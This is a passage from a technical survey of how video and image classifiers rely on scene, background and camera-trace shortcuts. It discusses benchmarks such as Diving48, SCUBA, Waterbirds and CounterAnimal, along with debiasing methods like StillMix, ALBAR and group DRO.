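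The problem can also appear when models describe videos in their own words. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (Zhu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) gives examples of models that, after further training on detailed captions, describe the surroundings correctly but invent actions to suit them. Most of these tests used open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the error rates may not apply to the much stronger commercial models of late 2026.

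### When using the scene is reasonable

A perfect observer would also use the scene. If an action looks the same wherever it takes place, the probability of each action, given the visible motion and the scene, is proportional to

*P*(motion | action) × *P*(action | scene)

Using the scene to identify an action becomes a fault when the scene outweighs clear evidence of the action. Suppose pitching is 1,000 times as common as violin playing on a baseball field, and a blurry clip from the field shows an arm movement that is five times as likely from a violinist as from a pitcher. Pitching is still the better guess, by 200 to 1. In a sharp clip, the movement might be a million times as likely from a violinist, making violin playing the better guess, by 1,000 to 1.

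HAT tests models on videos that pair actions and scenes at random, so the scene gives no information about the action. A model that does badly on HAT may still be the best choice for sorting ordinary holiday videos. Removing the background reduced the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' network on ordinary videos by more than half.

In surveillance and sports analysis, which Abdullah and colleagues give as examples, the scene is the same whether or not the action happens, as when telling swimming from drowning in a pool. The clips with a missing action are therefore a more relevant test for these uses than a clip of a violinist on a baseball field.

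## Training video models not to rely on the scene

When Zhou and colleagues trained networks on people pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, the networks relied less on the background but did worse on ordinary videos. Other researchers have built datasets in which the scene is a poor clue to the action, penalised networks for using the scene, or blended misleading pictures into the training videos. But a network that stops using the scene does not necessarily start using motion. It may use other static cues, such as recognising guitar playing by the guitar or swimming by the swimsuit.

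### Diving48, a dataset with one kind of scene

Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, measured how well a classifier can do on a dataset without seeing any motion. For a dataset *D* and a kind of information *φ*, such as scene features, the bias score is

*B*(*D*, *φ*) = log [*M*(*D*, *φ*) / *M*(chance)]

where *M*(*D*, *φ*) is the accuracy of a classifier that receives only that information and *M*(chance) is the accuracy of guessing. For scenes, the researchers ran a network trained to recognise 365 types of place on single frames, then trained a simple classifier to name the action from its output. For objects, they used a network trained on ImageNet. The last column of the table is calculated from the scene scores.

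| Dataset | Actions | Object score | Scene score | Accuracy from scene features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 68% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 2.92 | 37% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.09 | 60% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 13% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 7% |

The scores are hard to compare across datasets because the highest possible score depends on the number of actions. KTH and Diving48 have similar scores, but scene features identify the action in about two thirds of the KTH clips and only 7% of the Diving48 clips. The scene features also reflect more than the scene, since the network that produced them took the whole frame as input, including the people.

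The researchers built Diving48, a dataset of 18,404 clips of 48 types of competitive dive. Every clip shows much the same pool, board and spectators. The dives differ in take-off, number of somersaults and twists, and body position, and some pairs differ only in the number of somersaults. A convolutional network called C3D scored 11.5% when given 8 frames at a time and 27.6% when given 64, as expected if it had to follow the whole dive. But TSN, which analyses frames separately, reached 16.8%, about eight times chance, so single frames still contain useful information, probably the position of the diver's body.

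By 2021 the best methods reached about 80%, according to *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021). That paper also criticises the dataset for putting clips from the same competition in both the training and test sets, which means the test doesn't measure whether a network can recognise a dive at a new pool. If some venues hosted mostly difficult dives, a network could still use the venue as a clue.

Diving48 is more useful as a test than as a remedy, because learning to tell dives apart does not teach a network to ignore other scenes, such as a baseball field. Li, Li and Vasconcelos also tried selecting actions from existing datasets so that static cues would help less. From one dataset, their procedure selected hanging wallpaper, installing carpet and painting, which all happen in similar rooms. They selected only three actions at a time, because the number of combinations to check grows very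 quickly with the number of actions selected.

### Features that do not reveal the scene

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, kept the biased videos and changed the training loss instead. They added a scene classifier, which tries to name the scene from the video network's features. Its loss is

*L*(scene) = −Σ *p*ₘ log *s*ₘ

where *p*ₘ is the labelled probability that the video shows scene type *m*, and *s*ₘ is the scene classifier's estimate. As in the critic method for removing gender from image features, training makes the video network increase this loss, by minimising

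*L*(action) − *λL*(scene)

with *λ* set to 0.5. If this works, the features help to name the action but not the place.

Kinetics has no scene labels, so Choi and colleagues used the predictions of a network trained on photographs of places. They kept its probabilities for all 365 scene types because many types are nearly the same. After further training on HMDB51, the video network scored 56.2% with these soft labels, 54.5% with only the most likely scene as the label, and 53.6% without the scene loss.

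The other new loss uses copies of the videos in which plain boxes cover the people. If *q*ₖ is the probability that the network gives to action *k* for such a video, training maximises the entropy

*H* = −Σ *q*ₖ log *q*ₖ

Entropy is zero when the network gives one action all the probability and highest when it gives every action the same probability. The network thus learns to be uncertain when nobody is visible.

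Together, the two losses reduced the scene classifier's accuracy from 29.7% to 2.9%, compared with 0.3% for guessing. The paper does not describe training a new scene classifier on the final features, which might have recovered more scene information.

Choi and colleagues trained their network on about 76,000 Kinetics videos, then trained it further on other datasets. The table compares this network with one trained the same way but without the two losses.

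| Task | Without the two losses | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the action, HMDB51 | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| Naming the action, UCF101 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Naming the dive, Diving48 | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| Finding when an action starts and ends, THUMOS-14 (average precision) | 36.7% | 38.2% |
| Finding who is doing what, JHMDB (average precision) | 32.5% | 34.5% |

The researchers found that the relative gain in naming actions was larger where the scene was less informative, with a correlation of −0.90. But this correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because its seven data points are different splits of only three datasets.

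The gain on Diving48 could well come from better use of motion. But the network for JHMDB received one frame at a time, so its gain must have come from better use of something static, such as the person's pose or equipment.

### Static cues on the person

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, built two tests to distinguish these possibilities. For one, SCUBA, they cut the moving person out of a video and put them in front of a photograph of a place, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of stripes. HAT, the toolkit that swaps backgrounds between videos, uses the scene of another action, whereas SCUBA's pictures need not suggest any action. A network that relies on the background should do badly on SCUBA's videos.

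To make each SCUFO clip, the researchers repeated one frame of a SCUBA video, which removed the motion as well. A network can recognise the action in a SCUFO clip only from how the person looks in that frame, so they count a high score as a fault. They also report contrasted accuracy, the share of videos for which a network is right on the SCUBA version and wrong on the SCUFO version.

Crowd workers confirmed the action in 85% to 96% of the SCUBA videos, depending on the dataset. They only had to say whether the video showed a given action, which is much easier than choosing among 400 actions.

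The table gives results for a small video transformer, Swin-T. ActorCutMix and FAME are earlier methods that cut out people or moving regions and give them new backgrounds during training.

| Training method | HMDB51, normal | SCUBA | SCUFO | Kinetics, normal | SCUBA | SCUFO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% |
| Choi and colleagues | 74.7% | 40.0% | 20.2% | 72.2% | 42.3% | 21.5% |
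| ActorCutMix | 74.1% | 46.8% | 22.1% | 74.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 51.4% | 26.9% | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% |
| StillMix | 74.8% | 51.8% | 13.4% | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

The method of Choi and colleagues hardly helped on these tests, and it lowered ordinary accuracy on Kinetics by 1.7 percentage points. FAME raised accuracy on SCUBA considerably, but accuracy on SCUFO rose too. Pasting a guitarist onto new backgrounds stops the stage from predicting the label, but the guitar still predicts it, so a network can rely more on the guitar instead. The static cues in the foreground can't be cut out as well, because a person's clothes and movements occupy the same pixels.

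Some of the rise on SCUFO may reflect a general improvement rather than a shift towards static cues. A network trained on pasted people gets better at recognising anything about a pasted person, moving or not. On Kinetics, the SCUFO score was 44% of the SCUBA score with both ordinary training and FAME, so the balance between static and moving cues seems not to have changed. On HMDB51, the ratio rose from 47% to 52% with FAME, which suggests a shift towards static cues.

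A high SCUFO score may also not always be a fault. SCUFO treats both a golfer's shirt and the golfer's body position as static cues, but body position is part of the action, and even a still image of a golfer in mid-swing shows someone swinging a club.

### Blending still frames into the training videos

StillMix, the method that Li, Liu and colleagues propose, does not need to locate the person. It first trains a still-image network to name the action from single frames. It then collects frames for which that network is confident, since something static in them must suggest an action. During training, it blends some of the videos with one of these frames:

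*x̃* = *λx* + (1 − *λ*)*z*

Here *x* is the video, *z* is the frame repeated for the length of the video, and *λ* is a random number, usually close to 0.5. The blended video keeps the label of *x*, so a video of pull-ups with a faint, motionless golfer on a golf course laid over it is still labeled as pull-ups. After many such examples, the course and the golfer's clothes are no longer reliable signs of golf.

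The choice of frames matters less than how the blended video is labeled. In one experiment on HMDB51, a network called TSM had a contrasted accuracy of 6.5% with ordinary training and 33.1% with StillMix. It reached 31.2% with randomly chosen frames and 29.2% with the frames on which the still-image network was least confident. But when the researchers divided the label between the video and the frame in proportion to the blend, contrasted accuracy was only 5.1%. The benefit comes mainly from teaching the network to ignore the motionless part of the picture.

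To make the two kinds of cue conflict, Li, Liu and colleagues inserted a frozen person from another video next to the moving one. Swin-T named the moving person's action in 36.6% of these HMDB51 videos after ordinary training, 39.6% after FAME and 47.4% after StillMix. When it had to choose between the two people's actions, it usually chose the moving person's even after ordinary training (85.0%). It did so slightly less often after FAME (81.6%) and more often after StillMix (92.5%).

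StillMix barely lowered ordinary accuracy and added about 8% to the training time, but it helped only slightly on real footage. ARAS, a set of 1,038 real clips of Kinetics actions in rare scenes, comes from *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition* (2022). In a single training run, StillMix raised Swin-T's accuracy on ARAS from 60.2% to 62.5%, a gain of about 24 clips.

UniFormerV2, a larger model with much more pretraining, scored 81.8% on ARAS without any debiasing. It also scored 44.4% on SCUFO, compared with 18.2% for Swin-T, so a model can be much better at recognising actions from a frozen person and still cope well with unusual scenes. Adding StillMix raised UniFormerV2's ARAS score only to 83.1%.

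### Penalising correct answers on frozen clips

A more recent method makes the SCUFO test part of the training. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, take one frame from each training video and repeat it to make a frozen clip. The network should name the action in the moving video and fail to name it in the frozen one, so they minimise

*L* = CE(moving) − CE(frozen) + *a* Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ + *b*‖∇*F*‖

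CE is the ordinary classification loss, and the minus sign means that errors on the frozen clip lower the total loss. The third term is lowest when the network gives all actions the same probability *p*ₖ on the frozen clip. The last term limits how much the network's output *F* changes when that clip changes slightly, which makes training more stable. The constants *a* and *b* set the weights of the third and last terms.

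The table shows what happened on HMDB51 as the researchers added the terms. "Frozen rival" is the test with a second, motionless person.

| Terms added to ordinary training | Normal | SCUBA | SCUFO | Frozen rival | Contrasted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| Reward for errors | 72.6% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 42.3% |
| Reward for errors, equal probabilities | 72.2% | 46.8% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
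| All three | 72.8% | 53.5% | 1.5% | 48.1% | 53.2% |

The second row shows that contrasted accuracy can be misleading. Fioresi and colleagues found that this network still learned which static cues go with which action, but gave a confident wrong answer whenever the clip was frozen. It did worse than the ordinary network on SCUBA and on the frozen rival, yet its contrasted accuracy rose by 14 points because it no longer got any SCUFO clip right.

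The full method could in principle have a milder version of the same problem. A network can easily detect that all the frames of a clip are identical, so it could learn to give equal probabilities for those clips and still use the guitar whenever anything moves. The tests with moving people can rule this out, while a SCUFO score near zero cannot. On HMDB51, the full method improved on both of these tests by about 10 points, which is good evidence of a real change.

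The evidence is much weaker on Kinetics. Contrasted accuracy rose from 25.8% to 44.7%, but accuracy on SCUBA rose only from 43.0% to 44.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from failing on frozen clips. Accuracy on the real clips of ARAS rose from 57.6% to 59.8%, about as much as with StillMix. The method lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.1 points on HMDB51 and about half a point on Kinetics and UCF101.

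Fioresi and colleagues also found a fault in the UCF101 version of SCUBA. Its makers had cut people out with rectangular boxes, which kept some of the original background, such as the snow around a skier, and networks could use it as a shortcut. The ordinary network scored 42.3% on this version but 18.8% on a new one with exact outlines. StillMix's gain over the ordinary network fell from 16 points to 6. ALBAR had done worse than StillMix on the old version but did slightly better on the new one (26.3% against 24.7%).

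The researchers acknowledge that their method treats all static information as useless, although a guitar is good evidence of guitar playing.

### The cost on actions that need motion

If debiasing makes a network use motion, it should do the least harm to actions that people can recognise only from motion. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, tested 32 such actions from Kinetics, which earlier researchers had picked because people had trouble recognising them when the frames were out of order.

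One method trains two networks together. The first cannot properly use the order of the frames, so it has to rely on static cues. A penalty pushes the main network's features to be statistically independent of the first network's. Some versions also train the main network so that a scene classifier fails on its features, as in the method of Choi and colleagues.

| Training | Accuracy on the 32 actions | Person's action named after a background swap |
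| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 9.6% |
| Independence penalty only (two versions) | 74.5% to 76.8% | 16.1% |
| Penalty and scene classifier (four versions) | 69.5% to 78.0% | 14.4% to 15.3% |

Reliance on the background fell, but so did ordinary accuracy, by 3 to 11 points. On the full UCF101 dataset, where static cues are usually enough, accuracy fell by at most 3 points. If the networks had switched to motion, one would expect the larger drop there.

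This may be because people need motion to recognise these actions, while a network can use the scenery. The actions were chosen because people find them hard to recognise from shuffled frames, but that does not stop a network from telling them apart by their backgrounds. With the person removed from the video, the ordinary network kept 77% of its accuracy, naming about 62% of the actions correctly.

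### Showing that a model uses motion

Failing on frozen clips is indirect evidence that a network uses motion. A more direct test is whether it can recognise actions when motion is the only cue. In *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026), 22 people and a network learned five actions from normal videos, then had to recognise them in moving noise or dots, where no single frame shows a person. The network had separate pathways for form and motion. It needed the motion pathway to recognise actions in the noise and dots, while the form pathway improved its accuracy on normal videos. A network can therefore use both form and motion and still recognise actions from motion alone, which avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from suppressing static cues.

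Checks on individual actions can also show where a classifier isn't using motion. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) describes a method that marks which frames a classifier needs for their motion. For five cooking clips that the classifier labelled "wash" with about 90% confidence, the method marked an average of only 0.8 of the 8 frames. The classifier may have been recognising the sink or the running water. The paper proposes checking this by freezing the clips, which should hardly change the classifier's confidence if it doesn't need the motion.

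Most work on video language models has gone back to changing the data. *CounterVid* (2026) generates pairs of videos that show different actions in nearly the same scene, then trains a model to prefer the correct answer for each video and the correct video for each answer. The background no longer helps the model choose, but the person's pose or equipment still might. Abdullah and colleagues use clips that show a familiar scene without the expected action. They instead have models check how the people, objects and place relate to one another before accepting an action. Models then reported fewer actions that were not there. They would also do so if they had just become more willing to answer "None", so readers also need to know their accuracy on clips that do contain the action.

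*V-JEPA-LM* (2026) uses stricter pairs, made by playing clips of actions such as opening and closing both forwards and backwards. The correct answer changes with the direction, so nobody has to label the new clips by hand. Both versions contain the same frames, so the background, clothing and objects can't reveal which answer is right. This works only for actions that have an opposite, which excludes most actions in Kinetics. For other questions, *V-JEPA-LM* moves a window across still footage to imitate a moving camera, or joins clips and asks when an action happened.

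## Animals recognised by their backgrounds, and what happens in new surroundings

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service's top label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For two photographs of cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

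How a shortcut fails depends on what happens to the cue. Suppose a network trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand uses only the background to tell them apart.

| Change in the cue | Example | What the network does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes uninformative | Cows and camels each appear half the time on grass and half on sand | Gets about half of the animals right |
| It reverses | Cows stand on sand and camels on grass | Gets nearly all of them wrong |
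| It disappears | Each animal appears on a blank background | Depends on how the network happens to treat a blank |
| It takes new values | The animals stand on snow | Depends on whether snow looks more like grass or sand to the network |

The results are easiest to predict when the background no longer indicates the animal or indicates the wrong one, because the backgrounds are still of the kinds the network was trained on. Training does not determine how the network responds to a blank or new background.

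### ImageNet objects on swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version, the background came from a random class, making it uninformative. In another, all the objects of a class got backgrounds from one particular wrong class, which corresponds to a reversed cue.

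As with the swapped videos, a control version used backgrounds from the same class, to measure how much cutting and pasting alone hurt performance. The table shows results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the images in the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
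| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only (guessing gives 11%) | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Both networks lost about 20 percentage points between the unaltered images and the random backgrounds. The network trained on all of ImageNet lost 14 of those points when the images were edited and only 6 when the background class changed, while the other lost 6 with the editing and 14 with the background change. Xiao and colleagues take the smaller background gap as a sign of less dependence on backgrounds, but the network with that gap was hardly more accurate than the other on random backgrounds, and its gap was smaller mainly because it gained less from matching ones.

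The researchers also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with different backgrounds. It beat an ordinarily trained network by 17.3 points on random backgrounds and by 22.3 points on consistently wrong ones. The ordinary network must therefore have done a few points worse on consistently wrong backgrounds than on random ones. On unaltered photographs, where the background helps, the network trained on random backgrounds was less accurate than the ordinary one.

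Xiao and colleagues found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. This result uses the worst background for each object from a large collection, so it is a poor guide to how often such errors would occur in ordinary use.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the background cue by putting ImageNet objects on black, white or random-noise backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points. It was nearly the same on all three backgrounds, so the drop wasn't due to a particular colour. But some of the loss may come from how unnatural these backgrounds look rather than from the missing context.

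### Camera traps at new locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it detects heat or movement. The background at each location barely changes, and each location has its own mix of species, so a network can partly predict the animal by recognising the place. A new location has a background that the network has never seen.

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, which showed either one of 15 kinds of animal or no animal. They trained a network on images taken at ten of the locations on even-numbered days, then tested it on images from the same locations on odd-numbered days and on images from nine other locations. They also trained and tested a network on images cropped to a box around each animal.

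| Input | Errors at the training locations | Errors at new locations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference. Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the increase in error rate at new locations from 22 percentage points to 11. But the background does not seem to be the whole problem, because the error rate on cropped images was still more than twice as high at new locations as at old ones.

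A new location also changes the lighting, the distance and the angle. Some of the cameras used infrared light and others a white flash. In one case, the network mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon. Camera traps therefore show how much accuracy a network can lose in new surroundings, but not how much of the loss comes from a background shortcut.

Training on more photographs from the same places hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The researchers expected many more training locations to narrow the gap, but they wanted to study how well networks generalise from only a few.

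Detecting animals generalised to new locations better than identifying their species. A detection network that could use the whole burst of frames from each camera trigger did almost equally well at old and new locations. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed running a general animal detector first and then training a classifier on a small set of labelled images from the new region. They point out that a new region may also have species missing from the classifier's training data, a separate problem from the background. The Southwest photographs are still used in work such as *WildIng* (2026), which combines them with photographs from the African savanna to study the shift between regions.

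### Objects recognised by the objects beside them

The misleading context can also be another object. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, studied pairs of categories that usually appear together, such as a skateboard and a person. Classifiers recognised one less reliably in unedited photographs where the other was missing. To address this, the researchers reserved some of the network's features for objects that appear without their usual context. The remaining features could still use context, because the aim was to recognise skateboards without people while staying accurate on skateboards with them.

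Another approach is to show the network only the object. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to divide each image into objects, then gave each object separately to CLIP. They kept the object that a group of CLIP models was most certain about, assuming it was the main one. On UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading surroundings, this raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 95.2%. When they used the correct label to choose the object, accuracy reached 100%, so the remaining errors came from picking the wrong object.

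### Waterbirds and training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them in front of an ocean, a lake or a forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind appears on its usual background. The paper gives the total number of images (4,795) and the size of the smallest group, which are enough to estimate the other group sizes.

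| Group | Training images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, which gives enough examples to measure accuracy on the rare groups. But the researchers weight each group by its share of the training set when they calculate average accuracy, so the average estimates how well a network would do if the mix of birds and backgrounds stayed the same as in training. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

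Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so 56 images have little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ̂ = arg min_θ max_g (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*)

Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓ is the loss on image *x* with label *y*, and the sum runs over the *n*_g training images in group *g*. In practice, the method keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of a group with a high loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and multiplies each image's effect on the network by its group's weight. It requires a background label for every training image, but not for the test images.

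With the usual settings, however, a large network can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the loss is close to zero in every group and no group is left to improve. The network may have memorised those 56 birds without learning anything that helps it recognise new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting the training set perfectly. One method was to raise the penalty on large parameters, λ‖θ‖², to 10,000 times its usual strength, and another was to stop training after one pass through the data.

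| Setting | Ordinary training: average | Worst group | Group DRO: average | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation alone greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. When a network can't fit every image, ordinary training sacrifices accuracy on the group that contributes least to the average. With the strong penalty, the ordinary network was right on only 35.7% of the worst group's training images, against 97.5% for group DRO. Under the usual settings, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, but group DRO was already 17 points better on Waterbirds, although the paper's text describes it as no improvement under those settings.

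Overfitting is still worse for small groups, so the researchers also tried adding *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum. *C* is a constant and *n*_g is the number of images in the group, so the adjustment is about eight times as large for 56 images as for 3,500. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

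Drawing training images from all four groups equally often is simpler and gives much of the benefit. When the researchers tuned each method separately, this equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. Group labels also don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, with hair colour as the target, the researchers replaced the gender labels with lipstick labels and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still well above the 37.8% from ordinary training.

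### CLIP and photographs of animals in unusual places

Most of these results come from networks trained on at most about a million labelled images. CLIP-type models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, which show animals in many more places, but they still use backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land in the Waterbirds dataset. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that CLIP, when choosing between spiders and crabs, correctly identified only about 42% of spiders on a beach, which is worse than guessing.

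For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test from unedited photographs of animals. They collected the photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each species, they compared a CLIP model's accuracy on different backgrounds. If accuracy varied by more than 5 points, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

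One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. The table compares it with other CLIP models and with networks trained only on ImageNet. All the models chose from the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to choose the photographs) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
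| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, filtered data | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 88.6% | 80.5% | 8.1 |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data had smaller drops, but adding more data alone made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to the cues in this dataset. That conclusion is uncertain because they used a CLIP model's mistakes to choose the photographs, and a dataset built from an ImageNet network's mistakes might favour CLIP. The advantage is also sometimes small. ConvNeXt-B, for example, scores only 1.4 points higher on the hard photographs than the CLIP model that matches its accuracy on the easy ones.

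The background may cause only part of the drop. Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animals out of the CounterAnimal photographs and put them on plain grey. If the easy and hard photographs differed only in background, this should have closed the gap between them. For one CLIP model, the gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it seems to come from other differences between the photographs. For instance, a vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden.

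Bersch and colleagues avoid this problem because they paste the same kinds of object onto many backgrounds and do not use CLIP's mistakes to choose them. They ranked the backgrounds by how different the object originally in them is from the pasted one, based on how ten image classifiers represent the two classes internally. In all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the most different pairings than on the most similar ones.

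Although average accuracy fell steadily as the pairing of animal and background became stranger, it rose on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with signs of people. The steady decline also depends on how difference is measured, since measures based on language or on a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts gave different curves.

Wang and colleagues tested whether captions help, since they can mention the background separately from the animal. They trained CLIP further on objects with coloured backgrounds, where each class had its usual colour 80% of the time. CLIP handled new pairings of object and colour no better than a network trained on plain labels, even when the captions named the background colour. *From What to How* (2025), however, reports that CLIP is more robust to known spurious cues than simple classifiers are, and that larger versions do better. Large-scale pretraining thus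 seems to have weakened the background shortcut without removing it. These tests cover image encoders and classifiers, not the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

### Traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible to people, such as the faint traces that the camera, its settings and file compression leave in every photograph. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that these traces correlate with the subject of the picture. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

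To test whether such links cause a shortcut, they recompressed ImageNet using 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied the share of the class's images that used it. As the link grew stronger, the trained networks became more sensitive to compression. The networks recognised objects less accurately in the original test images, but more accurately in test images with the same link as the training set. They also became better at identifying the make of the camera, although only the compression had changed.

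The researchers found a similar pattern without altering any images. They trained CLIP-type networks on three sets of 6.4 million web images, chosen to strengthen, preserve or weaken the natural link between camera settings and subject. Camera traces interfered most with recognition in the networks trained on the set with the strongest link.

This may matter for the camera-trap photos, because cropping a photo to the animal removes the background but leaves traces of the camera, though nobody has tested it there. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing the colours of training images, blurring them and turning some of them grey made models much less sensitive to both compression and camera settings on ImageNet.

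### Using a language model to guide training

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can steer an image network away from shortcuts. Their explicit method rewards the network for treating two images as similar when the language model treats descriptions of their classes as similar. Their implicit method passes the image features through a fixed block of a language model before the final classification. They tested both methods on Waterbirds and on a version of CelebA in which nearly all the women in the training images were blonde and the men were not.

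| Group | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Non-blond men | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Blonde women | 92.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Blond men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
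| Non-blonde women | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |

The paper reports gains in relative terms, so its 94% gain for non-blonde women is a rise of 26 points. On CelebA, implicit guidance narrowed the gap between blonde and non-blonde women from 64 points to 43, which is good evidence of less reliance on hair colour.

The evidence from Waterbirds is weaker. Accuracy on waterbirds rose by 8 points on land but by 10 on water, so the gap between the two backgrounds did not shrink. The network seems to have improved at recognising waterbirds in general, and it still misclassified four out of five waterbirds on land.

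### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

Among networks that differ mainly in how well they recognise objects, ordinary accuracy can predict how they rank after a shift. Xiao and colleagues trained five designs of network on the same nine-class data. Their accuracies on unaltered images were 86.7%, 95.7%, 96.3%, 97.2% and 97.6%. On random backgrounds, they scored 54.2%, 69.4%, 75.6%, 78.0% and 78.0%. The order was the same apart from a tie at the top, but every network lost about 20 points or more.

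Average accuracy is a misleading way to compare networks that rely on the background to different degrees. Under the usual settings, ordinary training and group DRO had average accuracies within 0.1 points of each other on Waterbirds, but their worst-group accuracies differed by 17 points. The choice of training images can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used several methods to pick 10% of the Waterbirds training images. Networks trained on the different selections had similar average accuracies but very different worst-group accuracies. With small random selections, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

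In the compression experiment, a developer who split the recompressed images at random into training and test sets would have seen test accuracy rise as the link grew stronger, even though accuracy on the original images fell.

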